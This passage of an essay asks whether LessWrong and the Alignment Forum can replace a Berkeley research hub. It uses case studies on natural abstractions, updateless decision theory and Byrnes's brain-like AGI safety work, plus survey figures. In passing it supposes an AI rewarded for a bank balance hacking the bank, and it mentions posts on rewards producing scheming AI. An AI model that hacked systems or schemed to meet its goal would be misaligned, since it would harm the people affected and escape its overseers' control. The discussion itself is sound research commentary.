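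Readers quickly improved the result. One used Claude Fable to reduce *C* to 698, and later work brought it down to 96. Lorell had suspected that the true value was about 1.84, but a reader showed that it was at least 1.948. The same reader extended the theorem to any number of variables, mainly with GPT-5.6. They then noticed that the proof covered only the weaker condition, in which one part is left out, and went back to cover the stricter one.

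An AI model also contributed a refutation. One reader disliked adding the errors together and hoped for a theorem that treated the two conditions separately. The strict summary would have to make *X* and *Y* at least as independent as the loose one did, with a recovery error at most a fixed multiple of the loose one's. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let *X* be a fair coin toss and *Y* a copy of it with occasional mistakes, and let the loose summary *L* reveal *X* one time in a hundred and otherwise reveal nothing. *L* removes 1% of the connection between *X* and *Y*, with a tiny recovery error. A strict summary can't use randomness, so it can't reveal something only 1% of the time. It either reveals nothing and removes none of the connection, or has a recovery error at least a hundred times larger than *L*'s. Shrinking the 1% makes this gap as large as you like,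 so no fixed multiple is enough. The first reader agreed that this settled the question.

The same reader had used a lot of AI tokens on the original conjecture but doubted that it was especially important to the wider programme. I think that's right. The proof makes the simpler definition safer to use, but a constant of 96 is still too large to help much in practice, and the proof has no bearing on whether AI systems learn human concepts.

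### Tests on trained networks

Only experiments on networks can answer that, and the programme has produced few of them. In his reply to the 2023 critique, Wentworth mentioned some fairly simple checks from the previous summer on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He wrote that he was running experiments to guide his own thinking, not to convince others.

Most of the relevant work comes from machine learning researchers who study the Platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different neural networks increasingly represent the world in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that shared concepts are the normal outcome. They also point to the fact that engineers can often merge two trained networks into one that works.

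A 2025 result makes part of that idea exact for deep linear networks, a very simple kind that can only add up and rescale their inputs. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that when two of these networks have different sizes and are trained on different data by the standard method, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. This is surprising because most of the networks that would do the task perfectly don't match in this way, so the match must come from the training method. The proof also suggests at least six ways the match can fail.

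This supports Wentworth's second claim, that different learners find the same summaries, but only in a setting far simpler than a language model. It doesn't test his third claim, because the theorem doesn't compare the shared representation with any human concept. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether large trained networks meet the natural latent conditions. There may be few people available to do so, since *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time.

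### How much of this needed a hub

Natural abstractions are a better example than mesa-optimization of an idea that originated on the forum. Wentworth wrote the first post at an event in the Bay Area, but he was responding to a sequence that anyone could read, and he published his intermediate steps as he went. Readers who objected in 2021 could therefore influence the theory while he was still forming it. It is unclear how much of it he worked out in conversation with Lorell or others nearby.

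The exchanges were often good, but the longest one had help from outside the forum. Jenner, Lang and Chan met Wentworth before they published, which is probably why the discussion in the comments could start from a fairly exact list of disagreements. In the 2026 thread, readers worked from files that anyone could download and check, so meeting in person would have added little. That thread was more like the Polymath Project than like most arguments about alignment, because everyone agreed on what would count as a proof.

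Correction was slow until the claims became exact. The telephone theorem had no full proof for about a year and a half, and readers had little chance of finding errors in results that Wentworth had only sketched. When he and Lorell published a complete argument for a definite statement, two readers, Harwood and Gillen, found the flaw in about 20 hours of work. Wentworth and Lorell then marked the proof as invalid at the top of the post. No referee had asked the two readers to check the proof. The $500 had attracted them to the problem, even though they never had a chance to win it.

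Some people clearly took up the ideas through reading. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* is by someone who had been losing enthusiasm for interpretability, came across Wentworth's posts and started a project based on them, though their interests later moved elsewhere. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* presents a different proof of the theorem behind the translation result, which a reader worked out as an exercise. Other uptake depended on organised programmes. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an objection from 2024, grew out of a conversation among participants in a research fellowship, and its author found only when it was nearly finished that another forum post had already covered much of the same ground.

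One of the 2023 critics later had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less. The critic suggested several reasons, including that Wentworth was writing less about them, that other research directions had become more exciting, and that Wentworth no longer mentored for MATS, so junior researchers didn't encounter his ideas there. His posts were still online, but apparently many newcomers had been reading them because they knew him or someone who worked with him.

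## Ideas worked out mostly at a distance

People who met in person, often at programmes in the Bay Area, helped develop mesa-optimization, shard theory and natural abstractions. These cases can show that ideas spread on the forum and are sometimes corrected there, but not what the forum contributes on its own, because nobody can separate its effect from that of the meetings.

Authors who lived far from a hub and argued mostly in writing are better evidence of how useful a forum is without one. They are still a biased sample, because few people remember distant authors whose posts got no response. The known cases therefore probably make the forum look more useful than it is.

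### Paying after the coin has landed

In March 2009, within weeks of LessWrong's opening, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle about a being called Omega that never lies and is very good at predicting what people will do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

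Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth, on average,

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, but after the toss, paying only costs you $100. Omega doesn't need to be very reliable for paying to be the better policy. If it predicts correctly with probability *q*, payers average 5,000*q* − 50 dollars. Refusers average 5,000(1 − *q*) dollars, because Omega sometimes mistakes them for payers. Payers therefore do better on average whenever *q* is above 0.505.

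In standard accounts of rational choice, you should update, which means revising your probabilities in light of what you have seen, and then pick the best action. If you have seen tails, you put the chance of heads at zero and keep the $100. In updateless decision theory, you instead follow the policy that would have been best before you learned anything, which here includes paying the $100.

Wei Dai published the theory on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the algorithm, perhaps more than once. In Nesov's puzzle, the algorithm runs when Omega asks for the money and again, in effect, when Omega makes its prediction, so the output "give $100" has consequences in both places. The algorithm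 works out how the whole program would go for each possible output, always including the heads branch, and picks the output with the highest expected value.

An AI like this can still learn from evidence, because a policy can prescribe different outputs for different inputs. Dai gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The AI states the chance of red before each draw and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to say 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, which matches ordinary updating. The two methods lead to different choices only when what the AI does in one situation affects its results in another.

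The 2009 version chose an output for each input separately. In February 2010 Dai fixed what he called a bug, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, and the new version chose a complete policy at once. Suppose two copies of an AI wake up in a red room and a blue room, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers its own room alone has no reason to prefer either button. If both copies adopt the same complete policy, such as "left in the red room, right in the blue room", they win. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, expressed this version as a formula. The expected value of a policy *f* is

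EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over every possible history *E* of the world. *M* is how likely that history is if the agent follows *f*, and *U* is how much the agent values it. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before it looks at any input, and then follows that policy.

### Who contributed what

Dai had posted a similar idea in 2001 on everything-list, a mailing list he had started three years earlier for people interested in whether all possible universes exist. In the 2009 thread he recalled finding the idea a "really alien way of reasoning" that probably nobody could use even if it worked. He dropped it, partly because he was less interested in AI then, just as he later dropped his evolutionary argument about misaligned AI. This time discussion on LessWrong, rather than a workshop, brought him back to the idea.

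When Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on handling Nesov's puzzle, Dai replied that Nesov, who had invented the puzzle, also deserved the credit for not updating. Dai thought he had got the idea from one of Nesov's comments, and he claimed credit only for understanding Nesov and restating the solution more clearly.

Yudkowsky had a related theory, called timeless decision theory, but had never published it. He was saving it for a possible PhD thesis and also using the problem to test would-be AI researchers. Dai wrote his post because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. After reading it, Yudkowsky credited Dai with finding the key insight. Dai asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned it, since people had wasted a lot of time guessing. Dai's post prompted Yudkowsky to publish a summary of his theory six days later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which quoted Dai's complaint.

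Other people had worked out pieces of the theory offline. One commenter had noticed much the same rule with someone called Anna about four months before Nesov posted it, but they hadn't polished it for publication, partly because they didn't think it was the central insight. Yudkowsky had been discussing a similar notion with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom but hadn't thought to apply it to all updating. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a similar puzzle, joined the thread to compare the two versions. A reader commenting on Nesov's post pointed to a 2007 report in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described much the same case, devised by someone named Korff.

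The thread doesn't record where most of these people lived. Dai ended one comment by saying he would be at Mount Rainier for the rest of the day, which suggests he was in or near Washington State, roughly 1,000 kilometres from Berkeley. A workshop later helped refine the theory. Dai told a reader that he was working on a better formulation with people from a decision theory workshop at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, because participants had pointed out problems with the first one. The theory itself came out of public writing, and no other case does as well on the test of origin.

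### The argument about paying and cooperating

The obvious objection to paying is that it gets you nothing, since the coin has already landed and you can no longer win the $10,000. Nesov admitted this, and asked whether giving up real money for a gain that exists only in another branch could count as winning. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* called the result "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW".

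Supporters of paying asked people to imagine the other outcome. If Omega told you that you had missed out on $10,000 because you would have refused to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. To be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails. LessWrong's topic page on the puzzle also notes that people's intuitions depend on the wording. According to Yudkowsky, most people say they would pay if Omega is a familiar part of the world that makes such offers regularly.

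One sceptic invented a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Someone replied that once Omega is standing in front of you, you can forget about No-mega. Another reader objected that this is updating. If you may take Omega's arrival into account, it is hard to see why you should ignore the fact that the coin landed tails. Defenders answered that Omega was always much more likely than Omega with No-mega watching. This may well be right, but it makes the answer depend on the probabilities you start with, which Dai's rule doesn't specify.

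Some critics deny that a choice must be rational if the people who make it do well. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a related theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a puzzle with two transparent boxes. A predictor puts $1 million in one box if it expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other. Nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. But whatever you see in the boxes, you get $1,000 more by taking both, so the critic considers that the rational choice. Someone could say the same about refusing Omega, since a person who doesn't care what would have happened on heads makes no obvious mistake by keeping the $100.

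The longest argument under Dai's post was about two AIs whose builders enter them in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither AI can see the other's code. Dai thought the builders would want their AIs to defect, and so would have to add an exception to the theory. Yudkowsky replied that his theory needed no exception, because it recommends cooperating only if that makes the other AI's cooperation sufficiently more likely.

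Dai then asked about a builder with a brain injury that makes him defect without knowing it. This builder would take everyone else's money. When the example didn't persuade people, Dai set out his reasoning in eleven numbered steps and asked which ones they rejected. He concluded that an AI should cooperate if it expects a high enough share of the others to use the same theory, and that the share has to be very high if a few defectors could do a lot of damage. One participant accepted steps 3 to 9, but Nesov disputed step 4 because two such AIs might still have to bargain over who gives up more. Dai found that the exercise had cleared up a lot of his confusion, but he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how many builders would choose the theory. Another participant complained that the problem wouldn't stay solved after 100 comments, and said this was why people should formalise things.

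The exchange was close to dense argument, with a few people answering each other many times until they could name the step they disagreed about. Corrections were also quick. When Yudkowsky wrote that he still didn't know how to handle counterfactual mugging, Dai asked whether he had read the part of the post that solved it. Yudkowsky had skipped that part, which he blamed on lack of sleep.

Yudkowsky then found a consequence of Dai's rule that troubled him. Suppose that if a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room, and if it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a vast number wake up in green ones. If you find yourself in a red room, tails seems far more likely, but an agent using the rule would still behave as if the chances were even. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", but thought they might have to accept it unless someone found a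 simpler rule.

Dai thought the proposal had huge gaps. An AI can't run the whole world program to see what its output would do, so he assumed it had a "mathematical intuition" that would estimate the effects, but he left open how this intuition would work. Yudkowsky pointed out that Omega could use an unknown digit of pi in place of the coin, in which case the rule would have to give weight to a branch that is mathematically impossible. Dai also left open how to turn what people care about in the physical world into preferences about programs, and Nesov's bargaining problem remained.

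Strangers took up the theory. In May 2010, a newcomer who kept seeing the name wrote *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an explanation with less about AI in it. MIRI's research guide linked to Dai's post in 2014, as did *Embedded Agency* in 2018, so in this case the hub took up an idea from a forum thread. Academic philosophers were harder to reach. In 2009 Dai wondered how to interest them, but he had given up on academic writing after submitting a cryptography paper to a conference and receiving what he considered nonsensical reviews.

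### A brain that learns and a brain that steers

Steven Byrnes has worked this way for much longer, mostly as a sole author. His EA Forum profile describes him as a physicist by training who lives in Boston. He began blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, and the Astera Institute has funded his research since August 2022, according to *My AGI safety research* (2025).

His best-known work is a series of 15 posts, published between January and May 2022, about AI systems that would learn the way a brain does. The third post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex. Its outputs are useless at birth, and it learns everything during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows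 evolved rules encoded in the genes. It produces some reflexes directly and sends the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Squirrels and people have fairly similar learning subsystems, but different rewards lead squirrels to bury nuts and people to seek status.

The division explains why mammals process vision twice. A dark shape growing larger above a mouse is often a bird about to catch it, so the mouse needs to run the first time it sees such a shape. Genes connect that reaction to a simpler detector in the steering subsystem rather than to the visual cortex, because they can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent birds.

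The same problem makes human motives puzzling. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, but "colleague" is a learned concept that no gene could refer to. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay based largely on this work, uses laughter to illustrate Byrnes's proposed answer. A baby laughs at tickling because hardwired circuits respond to slight danger when nothing is seriously wrong. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict that response by strengthening its links to whichever neurons are usually active just before it. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the same predictor begins to respond to jokes. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

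Byrnes's worry about AI follows from this. People who build a brain-like AI will have to write its reward function, and they can choose to reward anything. Someone might reward it for increasing a bank balance, which would work well until the AI became capable enough to hack the bank. Byrnes argues that kindness won't appear by itself, because social instincts aren't necessary for intelligence, and some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack many of them. Developers would have to find out how those instincts work and choose to include them.

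Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and others with similar accounts of the division, and says Hawkins's writing pushed him towards it. He removed the outdated parts, worked out how the two halves interact and applied the result to AI safety. He did much of this by reading neuroscience and writing about it, which a person can do almost anywhere. His work is therefore evidence in favour of working at a distance, but weaker evidence of what threads can do, since the basic idea came from books and papers.

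### How readers changed Byrnes's work

Comment threads had more influence on later work. In his account of 2025, Byrnes credits patient, sceptical questions from a commenter, Sharmake Farah, with leading directly to two posts on how rewards could produce scheming or obedient AI systems. He also thanks readers who continue "long back-and-forths" until they have worked out a disagreement.

In January 2026 he revised the whole series. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) lists the changes. Many readers had struggled with a simplified model in one post, so he added a three-part introduction to it. Several people had told him that interpretability would solve the problem, so he added four reasons to doubt this. One is that a brain-like AI would keep changing while researchers tried to understand it. After an AI safety funder insisted that the desire for justice comes purely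 from reason, he added a section arguing that it ultimately comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Most of these changes improved the explanation or answered an objection, and the central division has stayed the same. When one reader asked whether curiosity might come from the learning part of the brain, Byrnes replied that some connections run between the two parts, so which side they belong to is partly a matter of labelling. A coworker, Seth Herd, made a more serious correction. He caught a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them completely. Public readers saw only the corrected version, so colleagues still did some of the reviewing that the forum might have done. Byrnes also went to two conferences and a workshop in 2025.

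Byrnes says his work on the alignment problem itself is going slowly, and he compared his work on it in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He has two kinds of plan and thinks both have severe problems. Developers could try to give the AI good desires at one moment, but it would keep learning, and its concepts might drift away from what the developers had meant. Or they could copy human social instincts into the reward function, but those instincts may work only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power.

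Pope and Turner drew on Byrnes's work for shard theory. Several people told him they wanted to cite the series but couldn't put forum posts in a bibliography, so with a volunteer's help he turned it into a 200-page document on a preprint server. Asterisk's essay took it to readers interested in neuroscience. The essay's author, who had argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, points to a 2023 study that found an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect such complexity if evolution wrote detailed instructions into those regions. The author also warns that researchers haven't confirmed the details of the theory, and testing it properly might take huge brain-mapping projects.

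The theory matters for AI safety mainly if developers build something brain-like. At the end of 2025 Byrnes guessed that language models would stop improving before they reached general intelligence, but they have advanced rapidly since. In *My research agenda and work*, another alignment researcher expects dangerous systems to grow out of language models, but accepts that brain-like systems might overtake them.

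### When hardly anyone can follow

Nesov's experience shows how an author working at a distance can fail to be understood. He had been arguing against updating for months, mostly in scattered comments, and Dai told him that readers almost had to have the same idea already to understand them. In the same thread, Nesov described a network of all the states an agent could reach and asked whether the description made sense. One reader needed two attempts and still didn't know what to make of it. Dai advised Nesov to write longer posts that explained why an idea mattered before giving the mathematics.

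Presentation, rather than distance, seems to have made the difference. Nesov was no further from his readers when he wrote those comments than when he posted the story about Omega, which set off one of the site's biggest arguments. Dai had spent days polishing his own post.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a larger test. Kosoy, who works in Israel, began publishing it on the Alignment Forum with Alexander Appel in 2020. It is a theory of how to learn and decide when the world is too complicated for any of your hypotheses to describe fully. In place of one probability for each event, the agent has a set of possible probabilities, and it chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. Suppose it knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7:

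| Bet | Worst expected result | Expected result if heads is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads | $4.00 | $5.50 |
| $10 on tails | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| $4.60 for certain | $4.60 | $4.60 |

An agent that settles on the middle value, 0.55, bets on heads, while Kosoy's agent takes the $4.60. The idea is simple in this example, but the full theory has to cover agents that learn over time, and the posts use advanced mathematics that many alignment researchers have never studied.

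The proofs are just as hard for a reader in Berkeley, so their difficulty probably explains more of any lack of response than distance does. Distance may make the problem worse, though, because readers who give up on a post usually leave no comment, and the author never learns which step they couldn't follow. Kosoy and Appel's work shows that people can publish ambitious theory on the forum even when the subject is neither popular nor easy, which is a modest point in the forum's favour as a place where ideas originate. Discussing, correcting and adopting those ideas all require enough people who can read the proofs, and a long, technical series may have very few such readers anywhere.

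## The argument that threads can replace a hub, premise by premise

Dai and Byrnes seem to have got a long way without living in Berkeley, so it is tempting to conclude that the forum could do nearly everything a hub does. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. People can write down whatever matters in conceptual alignment work.
2. Enough people outside the Bay Area take part.
3. Written exchange can be as dense as talk.
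4. Readers find errors, and authors fix them.
5. The people who decide what gets researched read the forum and answer there.

If any one of these five premises is badly wrong, the conclusion fails. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% sure that all five are true. The weaker claim that the forum helps people who have no hub requires much weaker assumptions.

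### What people can write down

The field has already put a lot into writing. In a December 2025 appeal to donors, Lightcone Infrastructure said that learning alignment research from public material in 2017 was practically impossible or took more than 200 hours. Newcomers depended on talking to a few people, mostly at MIRI or around Paul Christiano. Lightcone estimated that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts on LessWrong was enough. Rohin Shah wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Neither source was neutral, since Lightcone runs the site and Shah wrote one of its main sequences.

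A sceptic could say that the most valuable thing researchers learn from each other is judgement rather than claims, such as which problems deserve a year's work and when to give up on an approach. People learn this by watching others work, and nobody writes a post about every idea they drop after ten minutes. The forum preserves some of this, but only what authors thought worth posting. For example, Wentworth's earlier definitions of abstraction are still online, so a reader can see what he tried and why he moved on.

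Being nearby doesn't guarantee that people absorb any of this either. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) describes someone who joined Lightcone's shared office in Berkeley to work on a project and said they were looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. When Ben Pace, who helped run the office, asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, the newcomer admitted to not knowing much about Yudkowsky, whose essays had been free to read for well over a decade. The newcomer was repeating something a colleague often said.

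So the first premise is mostly true of arguments and definitions, but doubtful for judgement. It is also only about whether people *can* write things down, and many of the gaps in the public record exist because someone preferred not to.

### Who takes part, and from where

About half of the people who answer LessWrong's surveys live outside the United States, and so outside the Bay Area. In the 2024 survey, 274 of the 279 respondents named a country. Of these, 135 lived in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom, 18 in Canada, 16 in Germany and 12 in France. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 95 of that year's 186 respondents, or 51%, lived in the United States.

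The country figures don't show how many of the Americans live near San Francisco, but the share of respondents outside the Bay Area must be well over half. Most respondents also have little in-person contact with the community. In the 2024 survey, 175 of 269 said they didn't attend LessWrong meetups, and 91% had never been to a workshop like those the Center for Applied Rationality runs.

These are small samples of volunteers. The organiser, who writes as Screwtape, counted 558 responses in *2023 Survey Results* (2024). The next survey drew 279, partly because Screwtape advertised it less. Those 279 people are between 1% and 9% of the site's active users, given the range of the operator's estimate. The respondents are also keener than average. About 27% said that one of their own posts had reached the front page, and Screwtape did not believe this figure held for users in general.

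Most respondents aren't alignment researchers either. Only 62 of 260 fully considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 chose "sorta". The published results don't break these answers down by country, so the people who write about alignment could be much more concentrated in Berkeley than the people who read about it. There appears to be no published figure for where people who post on the Alignment Forum live.

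This premise faces a more serious problem if distant contributors who do well tend to move to the hub. Hubinger came to MIRI as an intern, and Turner moved from Oregon to a post in Berkeley. If this is the usual pattern, surveys will always find plenty of outsiders, but the most experienced people will keep moving to the hub. A defender can reply that people move for jobs, and that a good argument needs only a handful of capable participants, as the Polymath Project did. That seems right for most conceptual questions, but even a handful may be hard to find for something like infra-Bayesianism.

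### One conversation that everyone has read

The best-known case for a shared online forum dates from November 2016, when LessWrong was close to its lowest point. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argued that people trying to reduce the danger from AI had to make cumulative progress by thinking together. This required a single conversation in which they could reply to each other, use the same terms and build on arguments they had already accepted. If someone pointed out an error, others would have to answer or take it into account.

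This works only if there is one set of posts that everyone is expected to have read. LessWrong used to provide that common reading, Salamon wrote, but good writing had since scattered over many sites. An author could no longer count on a reply, even to a popular post, and could safely ignore evidence that someone had published elsewhere. Most of the benefit of a shared conversation goes to other people, so writers have little personal reason to maintain it. Salamon therefore asked them to treat posting and commenting on LessWrong as a civic virtue.

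None of these benefits requires people to live near each other, because a reader in Warsaw can open the same page as a reader in Berkeley. Salamon thought progress usually comes from smallish groups rather than millions of scattered people, but the members of a small group can also live far apart.

Her own example, though, was a gathering of five people who can all take it for granted that the others have read certain posts. Suppose each of them has a 90% chance of having read a given essay. The chance that all five have is

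0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If each has only a 50% chance, the probability drops to about 0.03. Even modest scattering therefore greatly reduces what a group can assume. In the 2024 survey, 111 of 270 respondents, or 41%, had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. The chance that five randomly chosen respondents had all done so would be about 1%. People who meet to discuss alignment aren't a random sample and probably share newer reading, but LessWrong as a whole is far from the condition Salamon described.

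The example also bears on whether the forum is a substitute for the hub or a complement to it. If having read the same material improves in-person conversation, the forum makes the hub more useful instead of replacing it.

Some people who replied to Salamon doubted that one site could hold everyone. One wrote that strong writers enjoy their independence. LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson at the start by insisting on original posts, and Scott Alexander had cited its rule against discussing politics as one reason for leaving. This commenter wanted a page of links to writing anywhere on the web, with discussion in one place. That would preserve most of what Salamon wanted, since readers need to share the texts and the argument but hardly need the texts to be on the same site.

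A shared conversation may still be sparse. The appeal to donors quotes a supporter who had studied philosophy at UNC and tried, with limited success, to discuss advanced AI with professors and graduate students there. On LessWrong this person got fast feedback. A philosophy paper on the same subjects took ten times as long to write, years to publish, and more years to get a reply from a stranger. For this person, the forum worked better than either a journal or a department of clever people who weren't interested in the subject.

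The supporter didn't compare it with a room of interested people, and the evidence on that comparison is less favorable to threads. Shah thought that private messages had been about five times faster than more public comments, and private messages work at any distance. I therefore accept the third premise for writing in general but reject it for public comments as people normally use them. The argument needs public comments, though, because two people who settle a question in a private chat are using neither an office nor the forum.

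### Whether errors get fixed

Forum readers have corrected important mistakes, such as the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. But we hear about these cases because someone fixed them, so they are a poor guide to how many errors survive.

One reply to Salamon describes how threads can fail. Critics of the site's accepted views were often told to read the Sequences. According to the commenter, those who did too often found that an earlier reader had made the same objection under the relevant essay and nobody had answered it. The commenter thought this habit did more than anything else to make LessWrong look like a cult.

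Another commenter had defended the habit, arguing that most objections to the basics were unoriginal and uninformed, and that a community that stops to debate every newcomer who asks "But what if nothing is real?" will never get to anything else. Good objections occasionally turned up. For example, someone had answered this commenter's post on Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities from consistent preferences, with an interesting series arguing that we shouldn't use probability at all. The critic proposed instead that people check whether an essay really addresses an objection before sending anyone to read it, which is sensible but takes far more work than downvoting.

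Readers can find an error without anyone having to fix it. Salamon's ideal includes both steps, but a public thread is much better at finding errors than at fixing them. A newcomer to the same discussion added that if only people with enough karma can vote, those without it will feel pressure to post what is already popular, which could turn the site into an echo chamber.

Some users tried to make scrutiny more reliable. LessWrong's topic page on intellectual progress lists a 2021 request for suggestions of Alignment Forum posts to review, made by Adam Shimi, who had reviewed the mesa-optimization sequence. Shimi, Joe Collman and a user called Gyrodiot then published a joint review of a post about what people could do with a trillion times more computing power. Volunteers would have had little reason to organise this if ordinary comments had regularly amounted to a review.

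The best defence of the forum here is that hubs preserve errors too. In an October 2022 message to colleagues, which Lightcone later published, Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in their social environment, and that many reported having better thoughts once they left Berkeley or kept some distance from the core of the community. Habryka didn't know whether their work showed this improvement. But someone whose friends, housing and next job all come from one small group will plausibly hesitate to call its favourite argument mistaken. Turner and Pope's challenge to the standard view of reward, which seems to have started in Oregon, fits that explanation, although one case can't establish it.

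### Who reads and who answers

People who matter in AI do read LessWrong, or have at least absorbed its ideas. Open Philanthropy twice surveyed people it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023. It asked what had helped them get into the field or work better. In 2023 respondents also chose their top four influences from a long list. These are some of the totals, rounded to the nearest five:

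| Influence | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 |
| Lightcone's other projects | 15 |

About one respondent in nine chose LessWrong, and some of those who chose Yudkowsky presumably read him there. University groups and conferences, where people meet in person, did better. But LessWrong was cheap for its impact. After the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated that the site had cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the organisation behind the EA Forum.

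Eli Rose, a grantmaker there, considered the surveys good evidence that the two sites had influenced careers and work in AI safety, but doubted that they captured harm well, because people who had been put off the field would not have received an invitation. The surveys also measure influence on individuals, not participation in an argument.

Lightcone Infrastructure's bolder claim is that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five companies it counts as the biggest AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). It also quotes Matt Clifford, chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who noticed that the risks people wanted to discuss when he visited China were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. Clifford didn't know how much of the similarity was cause and effect.

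Influential people do not always answer arguments on the forum. Pace complained in January 2023 that people kept framing alignment as a dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had far more money and staff than either, had "barely explicated his views on the topic". Habryka's message from the previous October gives stronger evidence of this. Several influential people had recently asked him to remove posts or comments, or to warn their authors, on subjects that included whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. None of them had first left a comment arguing for their own position. They evidently read the forum and cared what appeared on it, but they took their objections privately to the person who ran it.

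Researchers at AI companies do argue there, including Everitt, Krakovna and Nanda in threads described earlier. But a researcher who explains a paper in the comments usually doesn't set the company's priorities, and Dai found that even among researchers, many read and few wrote. This premise is the weakest of the five, because a hub gives people other ways to reach someone who won't reply in public, such as talking to them at lunch.

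A related charge, made by the forum's own users, is that it is insular. The 2024 survey asked respondents for the worst thing about LessWrong. The organiser used a language model to summarise the answers, and the summary listed worries about insularity and complaints about a point of view centred on the Bay Area. At least half the respondents live outside the United States, so the second complaint is odd unless the people who set the site's tone live in different places from its readers.

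Defenders can point to readers well outside the community. Clifford is one, and an article in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology* discussed LessWrong. Defenders can also question the usual practice of measuring academic neglect by citations. In its early years, the work on mesa-optimization drew far more links from forum posts than citations in papers, and some of Byrnes's readers felt unable to cite forum posts at all. Citation counts will therefore miss some academic readers, and they don't show how many.

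In 2022, Habryka worried that the alignment community was adopting machine learning's status hierarchy, because researchers increasingly seemed to need advanced knowledge of that field before they felt allowed to contribute. The former philosophy student, who remains a strong supporter, expects LessWrong to play a smaller role because people now have so many other places to discuss AI. If both are right, the forum is becoming less isolated from machine learning and losing influence over what alignment researchers work on.

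### The forum's builders also built a campus

The team that ran LessWrong had as much reason as anyone to believe that threads could replace a hub, yet in August 2021 it opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related causes. Pace and Habryka started in rented WeWork rooms to test whether anyone wanted such a place, and had it running within three weeks. About 500 to 600 people used it in some way over the next year and a half, and three organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main offices there.

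Rent came to $70,000 a month, food and drink to about $35,000 and contractors to about $5,000. With staff time worth roughly $75,000 a year, the total was

12 × ($70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000) + $75,000 ≈ $1.4 million a year

That happens to be about as much as Habryka later said the whole organisation needed to raise to survive 2026.

The office closed in March 2023. Habryka's main reason was a loss of trust in the wider community it served, which included effective altruists and AI companies as well as alignment researchers. The plan had assumed that this community was roughly on track and that more support would make it more effective. Habryka had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX greatly strengthened those doubts. By early 2023, Habryka thought that helping everyone in the community grow might be harmful, partly because people worried about AI had helped found the leading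 AI companies.

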